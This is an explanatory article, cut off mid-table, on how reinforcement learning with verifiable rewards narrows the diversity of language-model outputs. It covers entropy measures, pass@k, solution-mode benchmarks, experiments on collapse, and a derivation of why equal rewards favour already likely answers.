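# Entropy and diversity collapse when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs

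## What does it mean to train a model on its own outputs?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict each next word in a vast body of writing, and often then fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote or selected. Since about 2024, a further stage that needs no example answers from people has become central to making models better at mathematics and programming. The model answers a question several times, a program or a judge scores the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model then produces new answers, and the process repeats.

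After this training, a model usually succeeds more often on its first attempt, and its answers across many attempts become more alike. A fast-growing body of research is aimed at measuring, explaining and limiting the second effect. The terms "entropy" and "diversity" need some care, because researchers use them for several different quantities.

### The model as a policy

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt (the text that a user or developer supplies) and the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

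π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so papers call the model the policy and write it as π. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training. The base model is the model before this training began.

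Because the draw is random, the same prompt yields different responses. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how different. In the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, the sampling program divides every logit by T before converting it:

probability of token v = exp(logit of v / T) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at temperature T = 1, 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Training changes the logits themselves, which temperature leaves fixed.

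### Sample, score, update, sample again

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning models, documents one such run in detail. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 responses to each question at temperature 1 and scored them with simple rules. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of tests checked the code. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags. The system generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, updated the model once per batch, and then sampled again from the updated model. After 10,400 updates, using about 5.3 million responses, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

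Other methods use the same loop but change parts of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, compared them by where their responses come from and how much weight each token receives in the update. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) extended this comparison to much of the field in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

Expert iteration keeps the responses that pass the check, fine-tunes the model on them as if people had written them, and repeats this with the improved model. In each update, every token of a kept response has weight 1 and every token of a rejected response has weight 0. The two works above call the single-round version rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

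Filtered self-distillation uses the same update but allows a wider range of criteria for choosing which outputs to keep. Distillation ordinarily means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Here, a model is trained on its own outputs after a filter removes some of them. The filter may be based on correctness, length, format or a judge's opinion.

Online preference optimization scores responses by comparing them. The current model produces two or more responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. A widely used loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures both probabilities against a frozen reference copy of the model and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. DPO originally used a fixed set of pairs, but the online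 form keeps sampling new ones.

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program called a verifier checks each response and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The update then raises the probability of successful responses and lowers the probability of failed ones.

These methods differ in how soon fresh samples replace old ones. Data are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare fine-tuning on correct responses from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct responses from the current one. The two did about equally well early on, when the starting and current models were still nearly the same, but the on-policy version did clearly better later. This benefit is one reason developers accept the side effects of fresh sampling.

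### From a reward to a change in the model

The aim of the training is to maximize the expected reward, J = E[r(x, y)], where x comes from the training prompts and y from the policy. For one prompt, J is a sum over every possible response of its probability times its reward. Nobody can enumerate that sum, but a small identity helps. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this turns the slope of the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

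∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

Training with the policy gradient means sampling a response from the model, finding the change in the model's parameters that would make that response more probable, and taking a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. The update averages only over responses drawn from the model's policy, π, so a solution that is never sampled has no direct influence on it, however high its reward would have been.

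Raw rewards make the steps noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline b from the reward r. This doesn't change the average step as long as b does not depend on the response, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one and the slope of that sum is therefore zero. If b is the policy's average reward for the prompt, r − b is the advantage, which is positive when a response scores above that average and negative when it scores below.

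Older algorithms train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes it from the other responses to the same prompt:

A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose the prompt is "Write 24 as a sum of two primes" and a weak model produces eight rollouts. Two give 5 + 19, one gives 7 + 17, and five fail with answers such as 9 + 15. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The update raises the probability of the three successes and lowers that of the five failures. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, whether it was a decisive step or filler. Because each correct rollout has the same advantage,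 5 + 19, which was sampled twice, receives twice the total advantage of 7 + 17.

If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of each failure −0.38. If seven had been correct, each success would have had an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to drop the division because of this bias, but notes a drawback: doing so gives less weight to a rare success among many failures, which may be the example most worth learning from. With one success in eight, the advantage of that success would shrink from 2.65 to 0.875.

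If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. GRPO therefore needs some variation in outcomes to learn. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the harms of uniform rollouts, explaining that as the responses in a group become more alike, the advantages no longer distinguish between them and training stalls.

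Most implementations add two restraints on how far the policy moves. The first, clipping, matters because sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, for instance, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, then compared a single update on all 256 with the more usual eight updates on portions of them. After the first of those eight, the policy already differs from the one that generated the responses. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin, typically 20%, in the direction that the advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the update. The second restraint is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference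 model. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, while the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Some later work omits the penalty.

### Four kinds of entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw is. For the next token at one position, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over the vocabulary, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose a model can choose among only four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy with natural logarithms is 0.17. If they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28. Raising e to the entropy gives a more intuitive number, the count of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. This is 1.2 for the first distribution and 3.6 for the second. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of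 the token sampled there. The same token can therefore be sampled from a low-entropy distribution in one sentence and a high-entropy distribution in another.

Token entropy is the entropy of a model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in its responses. Training systems usually log this number, and most papers mean it by "policy entropy". Entropy collapse is its fall to near zero. Token entropy is often already low when training starts, because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model began at about 0.25, the equivalent of 1.3 equally likely tokens per position.

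The entropy over whole responses applies the same formula to complete texts. By the chain rule of probability, it equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, whereas token entropy is their average, so response entropy also depends on length. If a model averages 0.30 per token and its responses all run to 500 tokens, its response entropy is 150. If training halves the average to 0.15 while responses grow to 2,000 tokens, the response entropy doubles to 300.

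Neither number measures whether the answers differ. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) samples 32 responses per question, extracts the final answers and computes the entropy of how often each answer occurs. If 16 responses agree on one answer and two other answers get 8 each, this answer entropy is 1.04, regardless of how the wording varies. Wrong answers count too, so when a question has only one correct answer, a fall in answer entropy may just mean that the model gets it right more often. Answer entropy and token entropy can also move in opposite directions. For ProRL, a small model that went through an unusually long RLVR run, the paper reports that average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

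What most people have in mind when they worry about diversity is the number of good solutions that remain within reach. A solution mode is a class of responses that solve a problem in the same way or give the same valid answer. For the prompt about 24 there are three: 5 + 19, 7 + 17 and 11 + 13. "The primes are 5 and 19" and "19 + 5 = 24" belong to one mode. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, make the distinction exact by splitting the entropy of correct responses into two parts:

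entropy of correct responses = entropy over modes + average entropy within a mode

They count only responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, because a verifier that checks only the final answer will accept a correct one reached through faulty steps. A fall in the first part means the model has lost ways of solving the problem, while a fall in the second means only that its wording has become more uniform. Their full decomposition also separates out the uncertainty among failed responses, since total entropy can drop just because the model has stopped making a variety of mistakes.

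The hard part is deciding when two responses share a mode. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the question of judgement by choosing tasks where a program can settle it. In their graph-colouring problems each valid colouring is a mode, while in an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown the modes are different routes to the same target number. They measure diversity as the probability that two correct responses fall in different modes:

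diversity = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

where each q is the share of correct responses in one mode. If the correct answers for 24 split 50%, 30% and 20%, the diversity is 0.62. If they split 96%, 3% and 1%, it is 0.08, even though all three solutions still occur. This is diversity collapse: the solutions keep some probability, but the model's responses concentrate on few of them.

### Counting successes over many attempts

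Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is average accuracy. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k with large values of k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all, because a hard problem solved once in a hundred tries adds almost nothing to average accuracy. With so many tries at a math problem, a model can reach the right answer by luck despite faulty reasoning, so they also read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes.

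On any single problem, a higher p gives a higher pass@k. Across a set of problems, however, a model with a higher average p can have a lower average pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems with probability 0.2. After training, it might solve six of them with probability 0.8 and the other four with probability 0.001.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
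|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 85.6% |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate on a first attempt, but it trails from five attempts onward. Extra attempts help a lot on a problem the model solves 20% of the time and very little on one it solves 80% of the time, so higher accuracy on the six problems cannot make up for the four that the trained model now almost never solves. The last row shows that those four are still possible. A model of this kind gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with a thousand attempts it begins to solve them again. Wu and colleagues found a similar reversal on a leg-counting task. With one attempt, ProRL scored 28% and its base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

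Pass@k measures whether a model can still solve each problem within k attempts, which may or may not depend on retaining several approaches. It does not directly measure diversity, since a model that gives the same correct answer every time scores 100% at every k with zero diversity.

### Training data that move with the model

In ordinary supervised training, the dataset is fixed, so a rare example reappears regularly however the model changes. In the loops above, only the prompts are fixed. The model samples the responses that are scored, so each update changes the training data for the next one. Suppose a valid approach has a probability of 5%. It appears at least once in a group of eight rollouts about 34% of the time. If an update cuts its probability to 1%, that figure drops to about 8%, and the approach has far fewer chances to earn a reward and recover. The same mechanism speeds up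 learning when a newly successful approach becomes common enough to appear in most groups.

Before RLVR existed, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For a language model in the training loop, the data that shift are its own responses. The paper's main example is a content recommender that predicts clicks well because its recommendations have changed what users like, or driven away the users who were hard to predict. The paper argues that such shifts are neither good nor bad in themselves. A system that warns drivers of collisions also changes its own data, by preventing the crashes it predicts, and reinforcement learning usually encourages a learner to bring about situations in which it does better. The paper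 is concerned with shifts that raise the measured score in ways the designers did not intend.

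## How much do a model's answers narrow, and how is this measured?

The amount of narrowing depends on what counts as a different answer. If eight responses to the prompt about 24 all give 5 + 19 but word it differently, they count as varied when wordings are compared. In Countdown, eight correct responses that reach the target by different routes count as identical when only final answers are compared.

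### What each measure counts

For this reason, researchers often report several measures. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses four. The first is the number of distinct 4-grams (runs of four consecutive words or tokens) across all responses to a problem, divided by the total number of 4-grams. The second is the number of distinct final answers, and the third is token entropy. For the fourth, a classifier judges whether two solutions take the same approach, and the score is the number of resulting clusters divided by the number of responses.

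Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a second model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) averages the distance between the embeddings of every pair of responses. It also reports the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct responses that is close to 1 when they are all nearly identical. For models that reason before answering, the paper removes the reasoning before computing these scores, so they don't measure variety in how the model reached its answer.

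To compute semantic entropy, researchers group responses by meaning and take the entropy over the groups. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that its correlation with word-level measures varied across datasets, and interprets this as a sign that semantic entropy captures something those measures miss. That is plausible, but a weak correlation cannot show that the groups match what a reader would consider different ideas.

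Token entropy tracks variety of meaning to some degree. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that responses differed more in meaning when entropy per token was higher. This relation was nearly three times as steep after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may therefore have lower token entropy than its base model but give answers that differ as much in meaning, so measuring entropy alone can exaggerate the loss of diversity.

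| Measure | What it counts | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct 4-grams | Variety of wording | Paraphrases of one solution look like variety |
| Distinct final answers | Different end results | Ignores different routes to one result; wrong answers add to the count |
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about each next token | Does not separate wording from substance |
| Embedding distance, Vendi score | Differences in meaning | Depends on what the second model treats as similar |
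| Approach clusters | Different methods | Inherits the classifier's mistakes |
| Verified solution modes | Correct solutions that a program can tell apart | Needs a task where such a program exists |

### Solutions that a program can tell apart

The last row describes ModeBench, the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues that includes the graph-colouring and Countdown problems mentioned earlier. Each of its five tasks has its own definition of a mode.

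| Task | What the model must do | What defines a mode | Average known modes per problem, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no two linked points match | The complete colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The expression, ignoring the order within sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | The list of divisors returned | 229 |
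| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The sequence of intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutrition targets | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

In practice, the diversity score, 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …), is estimated as the fraction of pairs of correct responses that differ. If six of eight correct responses give one colouring and two give another, 12 of the 28 possible pairs differ, so the score is 0.43. The effective number of modes is 1 / (1 − score), here 1.75.

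A count of distinct correct solutions would be simpler, but it rises with accuracy. For example, if a problem has four modes and a model is correct 10% of the time, with its successes spread evenly over the four, eight attempts yield 0.73 distinct correct solutions on average. If training then makes the model correct every time, with 94% of its answers in one mode and 2% in each of the others, eight attempts yield 1.45 on average. The count about doubles, while the diversity score falls from 0.75 to 0.12.

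For the training experiment, d'Aliberti and colleagues used three small models, 384 training problems per task and 128 separate test problems. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, trained for eight passes through the training set, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They compared three objectives: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. For Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, diversity was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of three objectives and five tasks. Before training, the model could solve 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

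The average diversity of the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, fell by about 99% under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, compared with 51% to 65% for the two larger models. Before training, eight of its responses to a Python problem contained 7.99 different texts on average. By the end of training with Dr. GRPO, all eight were identical in each of the five runs. Sampling the trained model at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 restored little diversity. The highest average on any task with enough correct answers to measure was 0.021.

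Two features of the benchmark limit what can be concluded from these results. The training prompts ask for a bare answer with no reasoning, and a PantryPlan answer is just six digits, so the experiment tests which answers survive and provides little evidence about diversity of reasoning. The Python results also depend on a debatable definition of a distinct solution. When d'Aliberti and colleagues treated a divisor and its partner (3 and 6, for the number 18) as one choice, the gap between two training methods on somewhat harder problems shrank from 0.43 to 0.08 distinct solutions per prompt. This objection applies less to graph colouring and PantryPlan. For those tasks, the team drew 64 fresh responses per problem before and after training with Dr. GRPO, and diversity fell for every model and seed.

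### Concentration in finished models

d'Aliberti and colleagues used the same benchmark to test seven much stronger models available in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the first three of five difficulty levels, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with a mean diversity of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a mean diversity of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts.

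This comparison makes the small model look somewhat better than it is. The score is defined only for prompts that a model answers correctly at least twice, so the two figures cover different sets of problems. A model that is partly guessing will also spread its few correct answers over many modes without having mastered any of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 responses to 128 graph-colouring problems at the third level, and all of them were correct. Two responses to the same problem gave the same colouring 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the responses had been evenly spread. In another test, with 512 attempts per problem, the model found an average of 1.72 different colourings. On the Python task, it found an average of 1.34 different solutions out of roughly 355.

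Some of this narrowing comes from the prompt. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed advice about how to solve the MathIR equations, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more mode on average. The rest has no established cause. Developers train such models in several stages, including fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization and RLVR. Identifying which stage narrowed the answers would require copies of the same model saved between stages, not just the finished model.

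### Where in a response the alternatives disappear

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints, to find where in a response alternatives drop out. They chose Countdown because a solver can list every valid expression for a problem, and they grouped these expressions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, valid openings include "4 ×" and "5 −". Their 150 test problems had 379 valid openings, about 2.5 each.

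A model can fail to use an opening in two ways. It may never begin there, or it may begin and then make a mess of the arithmetic. The probability of a solution by that route is the product of the two steps:

P(solve by this opening) = P(choose the opening) × P(finish correctly, given the opening)

Zhou and Li call the first factor access and the second execution. They studied two training runs on 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They ran one themselves with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the baseline with a second network, and took the other from a public series of GRPO checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they sampled 320 responses per problem and computed solution coverage, the share of all valid expressions that appeared at least once.

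| Checkpoint | Accuracy of one attempt | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and by 43% in the GRPO run. The 67% drop is measured from the peak at step 50. The base model's coverage was lower than the final model's, mainly because fewer than 3% of its responses were in a format that the program could read. Early training taught the model the format, which let the program detect the range of its answers, and later training narrowed that range.

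A cleaner comparison uses the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. On these, single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, while coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the model was using about half as many solutions. The model stopped solving another 33 problems, even with 2,048 attempts at each. These are weaker evidence of lost solutions, because the late model never produced a readable answer to any of them in 320 attempts.

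To find where in a solution the probabilities had changed, Zhou and Li gave an early and a late checkpoint complete solutions written by the solver and measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to every token. In the PPO run, the probability of tokens before the first operator fell by a factor of about 90 on average (a shift of 4.50 in the natural logarithm), while that of later tokens fell by a factor of only 1.3 (a shift of 0.28). The logarithmic shift was therefore 16 times as large for the earlier tokens, compared with 11 times in the GRPO run.

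Those ratios are per token, and most of a solution comes after its opening. Summed over a whole solution in the PPO run, the shift was 8.5 before the first operator and 3.1 after it, so it was still larger in the opening, but by a factor of less than three. Some of the effect may also reflect the solver's phrasing. At the end of the GRPO run, the average opening token in the solver's text had a probability of about one in three million, although the model's own correct answers still included 57% of the valid openings.

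A second experiment does not depend on those probabilities. Zhou and Li gave the late PPO model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it finish the calculation. The model reached a valid solution through that opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the opening itself. Part of this increase is automatic, because a model given one opening cannot pick another. A fairer baseline is 7.0%, the share of all arithmetic paths from these openings that reach the target, and the model's success rate was about three times that. Its success rate with given openings had also risen during training, from 11.3% at step 50, while its own choice of openings became less even.

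The result was stronger for 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the step-275 model finished correctly 52.9% of the time. In a wider pool of 276 openings that the step-275 model did not use, it finished correctly only 8.7% of the time. So when an approach disappears from a model's samples, the model may still be able to carry it out about half the time, or only rarely.

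If the narrowing comes mostly from how the model chooses its opening, a fix should target that choice. Zhou and Li tried several such fixes, without further training, on 100 test problems with 64 attempts each.

| Change to the late PPO model | Accuracy of one attempt | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 10.4% |
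| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Average late layers with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the responses from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For the fifth row, Zhou and Li replaced the parameters of layers 20 to 28 with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. This raised coverage by 37% in relative terms with no measurable loss of accuracy. The repair is easy for anyone who has kept the earlier checkpoint, but coverage remained below half its level at step 50. Taking half the responses from the earlier checkpoint recovered more coverage but greatly reduced accuracy.

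Outside Countdown, nobody can list every solution, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in a response as a stand-in for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. Entropy over the first calculation fell by 30% at 7 billion parameters and by 41% at 14 billion. In one school word problem, the task is to work out how many cookies a baker made last year, given this year's total. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained version never did so in 64 responses, and it set up the same equation in 53 of them.

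The loss was smaller in OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through fine-tuning and DPO. The RLVR stage raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3%, while entropy over the first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14. OLMo and Qwen differ in many ways besides the order of their training stages, so this does not show that fine-tuning and DPO limited the loss.

### Reasoning that ignores the question

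All the comparisons so far are between responses to the same prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a failure that such comparisons cannot detect. They trained models as agents that act over several turns and write out reasoning before each action, in tasks such as pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban or shopping on a simulated website. During training, the reasoning often turned into boilerplate that would have suited any situation equally well. The paper calls this template collapse.

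Their explanation uses an identity from information theory. If X is the input and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the overall entropy of the reasoning. H(Z | X) is its entropy once the input is known, which within-prompt measures estimate. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the input and the reasoning, or how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

Suppose a model answers each of eight puzzles by picking at random from the same four stock paragraphs. The entropy within each puzzle is log 4, or 1.39, and the mutual information between puzzle and answer is zero. A second model picks at random from a separate set of four paragraphs for each puzzle, all written to fit that puzzle. Its entropy within each puzzle is the same, but its mutual information is log 8, or 2.08. A training log that tracks only the entropy within prompts would show the same value for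 both models.

Computing mutual information exactly is impractical for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They take the reasoning samples from one training batch and compute the probability the model assigns to each sample after every prompt in the batch. The matching score is how often the prompt that produced a sample gives it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning unrelated to its prompt would match 1.6% of the time by chance. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the matching score declined before task success did, while entropy stayed high.

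Across runs with different settings, the best variant of the paper's mutual-information measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final success, while the correlations for entropy lay between −0.11 and −0.14. The new measure is therefore a better indicator of success than entropy, but the correlation is only moderate. One way of selecting training data in the same paper raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8% even though the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

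Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. For these prompts, the reward has little effect on the update, while the KL penalty and any entropy bonus keep their full strength and do not depend on the prompt's content. To test this, they trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by how much the rewards varied. The model trained on the most variable quarter reached 21.1% success and a mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the model trained on the least variable quarter.

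As a remedy, the training program ranks each round's prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer prompts entered the update. But with GRPO on FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the agent slips at random, success fell by 3 points, and Wang and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering may itself reduce exploration.

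### Who gains from narrowing, and who loses

A person who asks once and uses the answer benefits, with almost no downside, when the model concentrates on one solution, as long as that solution is correct. On the 58 Countdown problems, such a user's success rate would have risen from one in nine to almost three in four, and they would never have noticed the missing alternatives.

When a verifier picks the best of many sampled responses, duplicates add cost but no benefit. d'Aliberti and colleagues doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts from 256 to 512 and gained between 0.14 and 0.27 colourings per problem. Splitting the budget between two models was more effective. For every pair they tried, four responses from each model contained more distinct solutions on average than eight from one of them, because different models concentrate on different answers.

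Narrowing also limits search programs that branch from a model's first step. Zhou and Li drew 256 responses to each of 200 school word problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model produced 9.0 different first calculations per problem, compared with 2.2 after RLVR, so a search would have about a quarter as many starting points.

Variety also matters when circumstances change after the model has answered. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers to a problem and then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. They compared ordinary Dr. GRPO with a version that also trains on stored examples of each solution found so far. The second model was more likely to have an answer that still worked, by about 20 percentage points in graph colouring and 10 points in PantryPlan. On MathIR, where both models had settled on nearly one solution, there was no real difference. The stored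 examples changed the model in other ways too, so variety may not explain the whole advantage.

In open-ended work such as brainstorming or fiction, people often ask for several options because no single one is correct. A loss of variety can also affect a group without its members noticing. Each of a hundred writers may be content with a suggested plot, and only someone who reads all hundred stories will see that they are alike. ModeBench cannot measure this loss because it requires a programmatic test for whether two solutions differ. It also doesn't measure whether the differences are valuable. PantryPlan's verifier, for example, checks stock, weight, nutrients and dietary restrictions but not taste, so some of the valid snacks that a trained model no longer proposes may be ones that nobody would want to eat.

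## Why does rewarding every correct answer equally favour a few of them?

In the colouring and Countdown experiments, every correct answer earned the same reward, yet the trained models mostly gave one or two of them. This happens because equal rewards still lead to unequal updates during training.

### The reward leaves the split open

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward for a prompt is simply the total probability of its m correct answers:

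J = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

If a question has two correct answers, a model that gives each half the time scores 1, and so does a model that gives the first 95% of the time and the second 5%, or only ever gives the first. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that gives only correct answers maximizes the objective, however it divides its probability among them. The split doesn't affect the score before training is complete either. A model with 80% accuracy scores the same whether it gives the two answers 40% of the time each or 79% and 1%.

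The reward therefore neither causes the narrowing nor resists it, so preferring an even split requires a separate reason. Lochab and colleagues consider what happens if some correct answers later become unusable, in the worst case the ones the model gives most often. A model that splits evenly over three answers still succeeds 67% of the time after losing one, whereas a model with a split of 96%, 3% and 1% succeeds only 4% of the time after losing its most common answer. They proved that the even split always does best in this worst case.

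### The likelier answer gains

The update rule determines how probability is split among the correct answers, because the objective doesn't. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) works out the rule's effect for a very simple policy that picks a complete answer from a fixed list. Each answer i has its own logit θᵢ, and the policy converts logits to probabilities as a language model does for tokens.

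Raising θᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pₖpᵢ. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢaᵢ

where r̄ is the average reward and aᵢ is the advantage. If training climbs this slope in very small steps, each logit changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

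d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The factor pᵢ appears because the model has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it. In a group of K rollouts, answer i turns up Kpᵢ times on average, and each appearance adds the same push. If A and B are both correct, each has an advantage of 1 minus the accuracy, and the formula becomes

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(1 − accuracy)

The right-hand side is positive whenever A is more likely than B and the model still makes mistakes. A's lead over B then grows, even though the verifier gives both the same reward.

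Suppose a model starts with correct route A at 30%, correct route B at 10% and a wrong answer at 60%. Two quantities stay constant as training proceeds: the sum of the three logits, and e^(−θ_B) − e^(−θ_A). Together they fix the whole path. If R is the ratio of A to B and the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, then

e^θ_A = 0.15(R − 1), e^θ_B = 0.15(1 − 1/R), e^θ_wrong = 0.8R / (R − 1)²

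Dividing each by the sum of all three gives the probabilities.

| Accuracy | Route A | Route B | A : B | Drift of log(A/B) | A : B with sixty wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 3 : 1 | 0.120 | 3 : 1 |
| 69% | 56% | 12% | 4.5 : 1 | 0.137 | 8.6 : 1 |
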